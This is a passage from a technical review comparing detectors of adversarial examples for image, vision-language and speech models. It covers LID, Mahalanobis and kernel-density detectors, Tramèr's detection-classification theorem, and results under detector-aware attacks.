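With κ = 10, the wrong class gets a probability of about 99.995%. The example's output is less than 0.0001 away from a fully confident prediction of that class, well inside the cluster of real images. Its 20 nearest neighbours are the ten images of the wrong class and ten from other classes, which gives an estimated LID of about 0.3, the same as for a normal image. The softmax layer therefore no longer helps detect the example, and the detector has to rely on earlier layers.

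Those layers may still carry some signal. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) reason that a high-confidence adversarial example is close to its original in pixel space but far from it at the output, so its features must move away gradually from layer to layer. At some intermediate layer, they should lie between the two classes. This may be why the AUCs in the table stay well above 50%, although Ma's released code also discards each image's nearest neighbour in a way that could inflate them.

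If the attack continues, it could push the features past the training images of the wrong class, where they would again be isolated and have a high LID. This would fit the partial recovery on MNIST between κ = 30 and κ = 40, but it is a guess, because Lu and colleagues do not report LID layer by layer.

### Training on a mixture of confidence levels

A real defender would have to train on several confidence levels at once. When Lu and colleagues did this, LID got worse, especially at low confidence. For C&W on CIFAR-10 at low confidence (κ = 0), the AUC fell from 99.1% to 84.2% and the detection rate from 89.2% to 44.6%. At high confidence (κ = 40), the AUC hardly changed (82.9% and 82.1%).

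Yang and colleagues repeated the exercise on a 20-layer ResNet and included other detectors. Their own method, ML-LOO, blanks out one pixel at a time and records how much the activity of various units changes. These changes tend to have a wider spread across pixels for adversarial examples than for normal images. A logistic regression combines the spreads for units in several layers.

They trained every detector on C&W examples with κ drawn at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29, a range chosen to make the network about as confident in the adversarial examples as in normal images. They then tested the detectors on new examples with κ drawn the same way, and on examples at κ = 0 and κ = 50. A second set of experiments used PGD and varied the confidence by changing the permitted perturbation size. The table gives AUCs for distinguishing adversarial examples from normal images, without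 noisy images as a control.

| Test examples | KD+BU | Mahalanobis | LID | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, κ = 0 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 44.5% | 71.1% |
| C&W, mixed | 62.0% | 64.0% | 64.9% | 84.0% |
| C&W, κ = 50 | 82.9% | 96.6% | 81.6% | 98.8% |
| PGD, low confidence | 60.6% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 76.7% |
| PGD, mixed | 75.3% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 95.3% |
| PGD, high confidence | 83.4% | 96.2% | 93.5% | 99.6% |

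When Yang and colleagues trained LID on ordinary C&W examples from the same network, its AUC was 99.0%. When they trained it on the mixture, its AUC was 44.5% at κ = 0, slightly worse than guessing. At a false alarm rate of 1%, LID detected 55% of the examples when trained on ordinary C&W examples and none when trained on the mixture. On mixed C&W examples it detected 1%, compared with 25% for ML-LOO.

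Here the most confident examples are the easiest to detect, which seems to contradict the earlier results. One possible reason is that these detectors trained partly on confident examples, while the ones that Athalye and colleagues tested did not. A detector may in effect learn how confident the network normally is and then flag inputs that deviate in the direction seen in training. The network is less confident than normal on examples at κ = 0 and more confident on examples at κ = 50, while the mixed examples are designed to match normal images. This explanation fits LID's reversal at κ = 0, but Yang and colleagues did not test it directly. They conclude that earlier accounts of what distinguishes adversarial examples may hold only near the decision boundary.

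Lu and colleagues measured an AUC between 82% and 84% for LID on mixed C&W examples on CIFAR-10, but it was only 64.9% here. The networks and the mixtures differed, and the negatives may have differed too, because Ma's standard procedure includes noisy images among them. ML-LOO's designers also ran the comparison in which it leads, and they tested it only against attackers unaware of the detector.

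### Examples transferred from another network

In their second experiment, Lu and colleagues made adversarial examples on Carlini and Wagner's published networks and tested them on the networks protected by LID. Each detector was again specific to one attack and one confidence level, and was trained on examples made directly on the protected network.

Many transferred examples do not fool the protected network, and a low detection rate matters less for those. Lu and colleagues also report how often that network classified the examples correctly, with and without the detector. The table shows the share of all examples that fooled the network and the share that fooled it without being flagged, both calculated from these figures. In the table, EAD selects its examples by the combined rule.

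| Attack | κ | MNIST: flagged | MNIST: fooled the network | MNIST: fooled it unflagged | CIFAR-10: flagged | CIFAR-10: fooled the network | CIFAR-10: fooled it unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0 | 25.9% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| C&W | 10 | 39.4% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| C&W | 20 | 34.7% | 42.0% | 28.5% | 16.1% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| C&W | 30 | 38.1% | 76.6% | 50.8% | 17.5% | 11.9% | 6.6% |
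| C&W | 40 | 36.3% | 94.8% | 61.4% | 17.7% | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| EAD | 0 | 38.2% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 14.5% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| EAD | 10 | 47.5% | 35.5% | 19.0% | 15.4% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| EAD | 20 | 36.3% | 71.3% | 48.4% | 21.8% | 18.2% | 9.6% |
| EAD | 30 | 29.4% | 91.8% | 65.8% | 21.1% | 22.6% | 13.8% |
| EAD | 40 | 31.3% | 98.2% | 68.0% | 23.4% | 30.7% | 19.4% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that LID has limited ability to characterise transferable examples. The MNIST results support this well. At κ = 40, almost every example fooled the network, and more than 60% did so without being flagged by LID. The CIFAR-10 evidence is weaker than the detection rates suggest. LID flagged only 1% of the C&W examples at κ = 0, but the network classified 96% of them correctly.

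Of the examples that fooled the network at κ = 40, LID caught between 31% and 38% across both datasets and both attacks, somewhat less than the 40% to 49% it caught when the examples came from the protected network itself.

### The detector-aware test by Ma and colleagues

Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about LID. They modified the C&W attack to try to lower an example's LID at the layer just before the softmax, and ran it on 1,000 normal images per dataset. When the detector used LID at that layer alone, the attack failed on 100% of the MNIST images, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the SVHN images. When the detector used every layer, the attack failed in all cases. They concluded that their method, unlike kernel density, does not become less effective when the attacker's objective targets it.

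These failure rates measure how well one particular search worked, and the search can fail for reasons unrelated to the detector's strength. The C&W attack does not limit the size of the change, so in principle it could turn a photograph of a truck into an ordinary photograph of a cat, which the classifier would label a cat and the detector would usually accept. A solution therefore almost always exists, even when the search gets stuck before finding one.

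According to Athalye and colleagues, the search probably failed because its gradient did not point towards a lower LID overall. LID depends on which images are an input's nearest neighbours, and these change as the input moves. The resulting examples either did not fool the classifier or still had a suspiciously high LID.

A detector-aware attacker can also do anything that an unaware one can. Since high-confidence examples got past LID without being adapted to it, an attack that fails nearly 100% of the time cannot be the best an informed attacker could do. The test against the full detector is even weaker evidence of robustness, because the attack tried to lower LID at only one layer while the detector measured it at all of them. The attack did get past the single-layer detector on about 43 of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and each success proves that the detector can be evaded on that image.

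Ma and colleagues wrote that their main goal was to characterise adversarial examples and that a pure defence would need stronger assumptions about the attacker. They claimed robustness to the C&W attack only at its normal low confidence and left other confidence levels to future work. Athalye and colleagues report that Ma's group also said in correspondence that LID was not meant as a defence.

This is a fair answer to the charge that someone broke their defence, but a weaker answer to the question of what LID characterises. If raising κ alone removes the difference in LID, the paper's claim about adversarial regions covers only some adversarial examples, mostly those near a boundary.

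### Why robust detection is almost as hard as robust classification

Results like these each concern one detector, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that applies to every detector, whatever score it uses.

The theorem concerns a network that can either classify an input or reject it. Such a detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within ε of x. The first condition rules out a detector that meets the second by rejecting everything. By the theorem, anyone who has a detector that is robust in this sense on, say, 90% of images can build a classifier, with no option to reject, that is correct on at least 90% of images under any change of up to ε/2.

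The classifier handles an input z, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, output the label it gives.
2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and output the label of that input. If there is none, output a random label.

To see why this works, suppose that the detector is robust on an image x and that z lies within ε/2 of x. The search in step 2 always finds an accepted input, because the detector accepts x and x is within ε/2 of z. The search may find a different input, but any input within ε/2 of z is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector gives the correct label to everything it accepts within ε of x, so the label of the input found is correct.

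Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword. A code can detect about twice as many errors as it can correct, and the theorem gives the same factor of two. The theorem holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including L∞ and L2. Tramèr notes that it also extends to randomised detectors, which would include those based on dropout.

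Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting every input that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. This detector also rejects normal images that lie too close to a decision boundary, so its accuracy on unaltered images can drop to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

Neither construction is practical, because searching every input within a given distance of an image is intractable for a deep network. Tramèr argues that even an accurate but extremely slow robust classifier would be very surprising, since nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness. On CIFAR-10, existing methods already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images but do much worse on attacked test images, which suggests that they need more data. Yet the construction needs no more data than the detector did. Tramèr acknowledges that this part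 of the argument is a judgement about the state of the field, not a proof.

He applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results would imply a classifier far more robust than any that existed in 2021. The table gives the two entries for the detectors discussed here.

| Detector | Dataset | L2 distance ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best robust classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
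| LID | MNIST | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |

The LID entry implies 99% accuracy under any change of up to 2.1. For comparison, the C&W attack needed a mean change of 2.05 to fool an ordinary MNIST network.

The translation is rough. Tramèr treats detection rates against a few fixed attacks as if they measured the worst case, which is more than Ma and colleagues claimed. The distance of 4.2 also appears to be the average size of their C&W changes on MNIST rather than an upper limit. Where a paper gives error rates, he adds up the false alarms, the missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary mistakes. This understates the claim made for the detector, because one image can be counted more than once. An AUC alone is not enough for the calculation.

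Results from certified methods, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, suggest that the factor of two is realistic. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison was 39% accurate under L∞ changes of up to 4/255. By the converse, a detector should be able to reach 39% at 8/255, and the certified detector he looked at reached 37%. At twice these distances, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%.

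A detector can catch nearly all the examples of an unaware attacker without contradicting the theorem. High AUCs against FGSM or low-confidence C&W imply nothing about robust classification unless someone takes them as evidence about every possible change. The theorem gives readers a way to judge a strong claim before anyone has broken the detector, although it does not show that the claim is false, since the detector might contain a breakthrough. For example, a claim of 90% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 for L∞ changes of up to 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, where the best one that Tramèr knew of, trained without extra data, reached about 79%.

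## Comparisons on larger networks and newer attacks

In their own experiments on fairly small convolutional networks, Ma and colleagues ranked LID above kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty. When other researchers compared LID with kernel density on larger image classifiers, LID usually did better. But a detector from later in 2018, based on the Mahalanobis distance, generally beat both. On models that combine images with text, the ranking depends on the model and the attack.

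### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), describe each class by a single Gaussian distribution in feature space. Write f(x) for the features of an input x at some layer. The defender prepares the detector in two steps:

1. For each class c, average the features of its training examples to get the class mean μ_c.
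2. Subtract the class mean from every training example's features, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. It records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together.

The score of a new input is then

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

This score is zero if the input is at a class mean and becomes more negative as the input moves away from all of them, so a low score is suspicious. The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ rescales the distances. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 5 in one direction and 0.5 in another, with no correlation between them. An input 4 units from the mean in the first direction has a squared distance of (4/5)² = 0.64, while one 2 units away in the second has a squared distance of (2/0.5)² = 16. The second input is therefore ranked as more unusual, even though it is closer to the mean in straight-line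 distance.

Kernel density puts a small round Gaussian on every training example, while the Mahalanobis detector puts one large stretched Gaussian on every class. At very large bandwidths, kernel density also ranks inputs by their distance from the class centre. The Mahalanobis score resembles that limit, but its Gaussian fits the shape of the data better. The Mahalanobis detector can't detect gaps inside a class. If a class forms two separate clusters, the empty point halfway between them gets the best possible Mahalanobis score, but kernel density with a suitable bandwidth would flag it.

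With ten classes and 512 features, the Mahalanobis detector stores about 267,000 numbers for the means and the covariance matrix, while kernel density stores 25.6 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Kernel density also compares an input with the class the network predicts, whereas the Mahalanobis detector uses the nearest class.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian shape by a link to the softmax. If every class had Gaussian features with the same covariance, Bayes' rule would make the probability of class c proportional to

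exp(μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f(x) − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + ln p_c)

where p_c is the share of inputs that belong to class c. The squared term in f(x) is the same for every class and cancels. What remains is a softmax of a linear function of the features, exactly the form of a network's last layer. They infer that the features of a trained network might be Gaussian. The implication only runs one way, though, since many other distributions also lead to a softmax of this form.

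Lee and colleagues classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This is good evidence that the class means are in the right places, but a detector depends more on how quickly the data thin out far from the means, which accuracy measures poorly.

The full detector computes the score at the end of each block of layers and combines the scores with logistic regression, much as the LID detector does. To keep the covariance matrices small, it first averages each channel over the whole image, so a layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values yields 64 numbers instead of 65,536.

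Before scoring an input, the detector also moves each pixel slightly in the direction that brings the input's features closer to the nearest class mean. FGSM takes the same kind of step, but to increase the classifier's loss. Lee and colleagues found that this preprocessing makes normal and abnormal inputs easier to separate.

In telling SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, the plain score had an AUC of 93.92%. Adding the reversed FGSM step raised the AUC to 98.30%, using several layers instead raised it to 98.37%, and doing both raised it to 99.14%. The main text has no such breakdown for adversarial examples.

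### Lee and colleagues' comparison

Lee and colleagues tested a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. They trained the detectors on 10% of the test images and evaluated them on the rest, whereas Ma and colleagues had trained on 80%. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and C&W, none of which was designed to evade a detector.

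Their baseline combines kernel density with what they call predictive uncertainty (PU), the highest softmax probability from a single run. PU doesn't use dropout, so this experiment doesn't test Bayesian uncertainty. The table gives the AUCs on CIFAR-10.

| Network and attack | KD+PU, same attack | LID, same attack | Mahalanobis, same attack | KD+PU, trained on FGSM | LID, trained on FGSM | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM |
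|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, FGSM | 81.21% | 99.69% | 99.94% | 83.51% | 99.69% | 99.94% |
| ResNet, BIM | 82.28% | 96.28% | 99.57% | 16.16% | 95.38% | 98.91% |
| ResNet, DeepFool | 81.07% | 88.51% | 91.57% | 76.80% | 71.86% | 78.06% |
| ResNet, C&W | 55.93% | 82.23% | 95.84% | 56.30% | 77.53% | 93.90% |
| DenseNet, FGSM | 85.96% | 98.20% | 99.94% | 85.96% | 98.20% | 99.94% |
| DenseNet, BIM | 96.80% | 99.74% | 99.78% | 3.10% | 94.55% | 99.51% |
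| DenseNet, DeepFool | 68.05% | 85.14% | 83.41% | 68.34% | 70.86% | 83.42% |
| DenseNet, C&W | 58.72% | 80.05% | 87.31% | 53.21% | 71.50% | 87.95% |

Lee and colleagues also ran the tests on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, for a total of 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. When the detectors were trained and tested on the same attack, LID still beat KD+PU in 23 combinations, and the Mahalanobis detector beat LID in 23.

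The right half of the table, where the detectors had seen only FGSM, is more relevant to a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect. There, the Mahalanobis detector beat LID in all 18 tests on other attacks. LID beat KD+PU in 14 of the 18, and three of its four losses were on DeepFool. LID's lead had also shrunk in the original version of this test.

The baseline's AUCs of 3.10% and 16.16% on BIM look like the BIM-b reversal again. FGSM probably lowered the network's confidence and BIM raised it above normal, so a detector trained on FGSM rated BIM examples as less likely to be adversarial than normal ones. On the DenseNet, 3.10% is almost 100% minus the 96.80% the baseline reached when trained on BIM. A detector that combines two scores wouldn't normally reverse so neatly, which suggests that its output depended mostly on the confidence score and very little on density.

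The detectors differ in several ways besides the covariance matrix, and any of these could account for part of the gaps. LID's neighbours came from a minibatch in the original design, while the Mahalanobis detector's class means and covariances use all the training images. The Mahalanobis detector also has the reversed FGSM step, and the density baseline, as Feinman and colleagues designed it, uses only the last hidden layer.

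In their introduction, Lee and colleagues describe their 95.8% result on C&W as the share of adversarial examples detected while accepting 95% of normal images. Their results table and the discussion of it give the same number as an AUC, which is probably right. The distinction matters because an AUC of 95.84% guarantees detecting only 17% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, although the actual detection rate is probably much higher.

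The Mahalanobis detector did no better than LID, however, when Yang and colleagues tested both on C&W examples with mixed confidence levels.

### LID's AUC on one attack, across studies

Several groups have tested LID against the C&W attack on CIFAR-10, always with a detector trained on that attack. They report AUCs from 80% to 99%.

| Study | Network | LID's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 12-layer convolutional network | 98.94% |
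| Lu and colleagues (κ = 0) | the same network design | 99.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 20-layer ResNet | 99.0% |
| Lorenz and colleagues, rectified linear outputs | wide ResNet | 98.8% |
| Lorenz and colleagues, convolutional outputs | wide ResNet | 81.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | 34-layer ResNet | 82.23% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100-layer DenseNet | 80.05% |

LID reached 99% on two ResNets, so a larger network can't fully explain the lower figures. Lee and colleagues may have computed LID on less suitable features, since the choice of outputs alone accounts for the gap between the two rows from Lorenz and colleagues.

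The type of attack could also matter. Ma's code uses attacks aimed at a chosen class. Aldahdooh and colleagues note that these tend to need larger changes than attacks that accept any wrong class, which should make them easier to detect. The papers also used different negatives. Ma and colleagues included noisy images, Yang and colleagues did not, and Lee and colleagues mention only normal and adversarial images in their main text. Noisy images usually make the task harder, so including them doesn't explain why the original figure is among the highest.

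Detectors can therefore be compared only within a single experiment, not across rows. On the same ResNet with the same C&W adversarial examples, LID scored almost 14 points below the Mahalanobis detector's 95.84%, even though LID's figure in its original paper was higher, at 98.94%.

Carlini and Wagner had shown how to break ten detectors, but they hadn't measured the detectors against one another. Aldahdooh and colleagues set up a common test to do this in their 2021 review. They describe it as the first such comparison across a range of attack types. It covered eight detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Some attacks used full access to the classifier and others didn't. They also released their testing code and a website where other researchers can add results.

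### A more robust covariance estimate

*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (July 2026) keeps the Mahalanobis distance but estimates the covariance differently. Lee and colleagues assume that all classes share one covariance matrix, while the newer framework fits a separate matrix for each class. Before fitting, it removes outliers from the normal examples, discarding either whole examples or single feature values.

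Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class takes a lot of data. The 500 training images of a CIFAR-100 class vary around their mean in at most 499 directions, so with 512 features the ordinary covariance matrix of one class has no inverse and the distance can't be computed. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by pooling all the classes to estimate one shared matrix. The 2026 framework handles it by randomly projecting the features onto fewer dimensions, tying the class matrices to a shared one, and keeping their smallest eigenvalues from falling below a set floor.

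On CIFAR-10, the framework matched or exceeded both the original Mahalanobis detector and LID against FGSM and BIM, but it fell behind the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100. Its designers also attacked ImageNet classifiers with Diff-PGD, which uses a diffusion model to make the changes harder to notice, but they don't say in their discussion which detector did best against it.

Clean benchmark images probably contain few gross outliers, so discarding some images may do more harm than good. The comparison used standard attacks aimed at the classifier and did not include kernel density or dropout uncertainty. It gives no reason to prefer LID to the Mahalanobis detector.

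### Vision-language models

A vision-language model turns images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the text describes the image. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with prompts such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. CLIP keeps separate embeddings for images and text, while ALBEF and TCL also fuse them into a joint embedding.

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied four geometric scores to these models: LID, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours (k-NN distance). James Bailey and Sarah Erfani worked on both this paper and the original LID paper, so the test is not fully independent.

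The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8/255 over ten steps. Some moved the image's embedding away from its original position, others moved the fused embedding, and Co-Attack altered the image and text together. The LID detector combined several layers with logistic regression, and the other three detectors used a threshold on the image encoder's output. The table gives the detectors' AUCs on ImageNet against attackers unaware of the detector.

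| Model and attack | LID | k-NN distance | Mahalanobis | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a ResNet-50, image embedding | 99.31% | 99.65% | 96.62% | 98.72% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50, Co-Attack | 99.50% | 99.67% | 97.28% | 99.33% |
| ALBEF, image embedding | 91.85% | 98.60% | 99.94% | 96.78% |
| ALBEF, fused embedding | 78.77% | 51.92% | 81.41% | 66.83% |
| ALBEF, Co-Attack | 93.85% | 98.64% | 99.93% | 96.67% |

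LID slightly outperforms kernel density on CLIP, as in the original ranking, but on ALBEF kernel density does better against two of the three attacks. On those two attacks, LID is the weakest of the four detectors, even though it is the only one that uses several layers. Catching 95% of the attacks on ALBEF's image embedding would mean falsely flagging 29.41% of clean images with LID, 16.93% with kernel density and 0.20% with Mahalanobis distance.

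Most of these attacks are designed to displace the embedding that the detectors use, and an embedding pushed far from its starting point is likely to end up far from other embeddings too. This makes the high AUCs less impressive. When the attack targets the fused embedding instead, k-NN distance on the image encoder's output is barely better than guessing. LID does better here, probably because Hasanebrahimi and colleagues included the fused layers among its features.

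On CIFAR-10, every score had an AUC of at least 99.2% against every attack shown for these two models. These figures cannot be compared directly with the CIFAR-10 results of Ma and colleagues, because the models, attacks and features differ. The test set here also contained equal numbers of clean and adversarial examples, with no mention of noisy copies.

The scores also differ from the originals. For CLIP, the LID estimate uses 100 neighbours from a reference batch of 128, so it covers most of the batch and is hardly local. The formulas for kernel density and Mahalanobis distance do not separate classes, although the researchers left both scores out of their retrieval tests because they said these need class labels. The reference batch excludes the original version of the image being scored, which is an improvement because Ma's code does not guarantee this.

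Hasanebrahimi and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the scores work. It states that an embedding far enough off the data manifold is, on average, farther from random clean embeddings than a clean embedding is. Being off the manifold doesn't guarantee this. If clean embeddings lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, the centre is 1 away from each of them, but two random points on the circle are 1.27 apart on average. The result must therefore also depend on assumptions about the shape of the data and the direction of the attack.

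### An attacker who knows about GeoDetect

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested a detector-aware attack against LID and k-NN distance on image retrieval. The attacker subtracts a tenth of the detector's score from the quantity that the attack maximises, which favours damaging changes that also keep the score low. The attacker knows the scoring method but computes the score with a different batch of reference images from the defender's. The table gives the AUCs on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, for attacks on the image embedding.

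| Model | k-NN distance, unaware | k-NN distance, aware | LID, unaware | LID, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 99.99% | 67.82% | 98.45% | 83.81% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 100% | 61.16% | 99.37% | 31.56% |
| ALBEF | 99.75% | 51.38% | 94.99% | 71.78% |
| TCL | 96.10% | 51.27% | 90.88% | 77.15% |

They conclude that GeoDetect "remains robust under this challenging setting". The table doesn't support that for k-NN distance, which drops to about chance on ALBEF and TCL. LID performs better on three of the models, but on the fourth its AUC falls well below 50%. On COCO, a second collection of captioned photographs, LID's AUC stays above 83% for every model and attack.

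Even the better LID results may overstate how well the detector works. When the attack targeted ALBEF's fused embedding on Flickr30k, making it account for LID raised the detector's AUC from 74.26% to 89.83%. As in the detector-aware test by Ma and colleagues, this suggests a poor search by the attack rather than a strong defence. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also used smaller reference batches for ALBEF and TCL in the detector-aware tests, which alone could have changed the scores.

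### Speech recognition

*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, from May 2026, examines whether LID responds to adversarial changes in sound. Erfani and Bailey also co-wrote this paper. The two speech models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, each have 12 transformer layers and learn from recordings without transcripts. The benign changes are random noise, the babble of many voices and a second speaker. The adversarial changes are made with PGD, used either to distort the last layer's output or to cause transcription errors.

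The signal-to-noise ratio ranges from 0 to 40 decibels. At 0 decibels the added sound has the same amplitude as the speech, at 20 it has a tenth of the amplitude, and at 40 a hundredth. At low ratios, every kind of change raised LID. At high ratios, recordings with benign noise had nearly the same LID as clean ones, but adversarial recordings still had higher LID in the early layers.

The contrast at high ratios agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that LID was higher for C&W images than for noisy copies. However, the signal appeared in different layers than in their CIFAR-10 results, where it was limited to layers near the output. A classifier given one LID value per layer separated adversarial from benign recordings with AUCs between 78% and 100%. Transcription errors also tended to increase with LID.

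Two choices in the method make the rise in LID harder to interpret. The distances are measured between recordings altered in the same way, so in the main analysis an adversarial sound's neighbours are other adversarial sounds, whereas Ma and colleagues always measured distances to normal examples. The procedure for choosing the number of neighbours also favours values that produce a large increase over clean speech, which makes finding an increase more likely.

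The noise control is fairest at high ratios. The random noise starts at a fixed strength, and the researchers reduce it when it exceeds the limit but never increase it, so at low ratios it can be weaker than the adversarial change it is meant to match. Neither version of PGD is designed to keep LID low, so the AUCs apply only to an attacker unaware of the detector.
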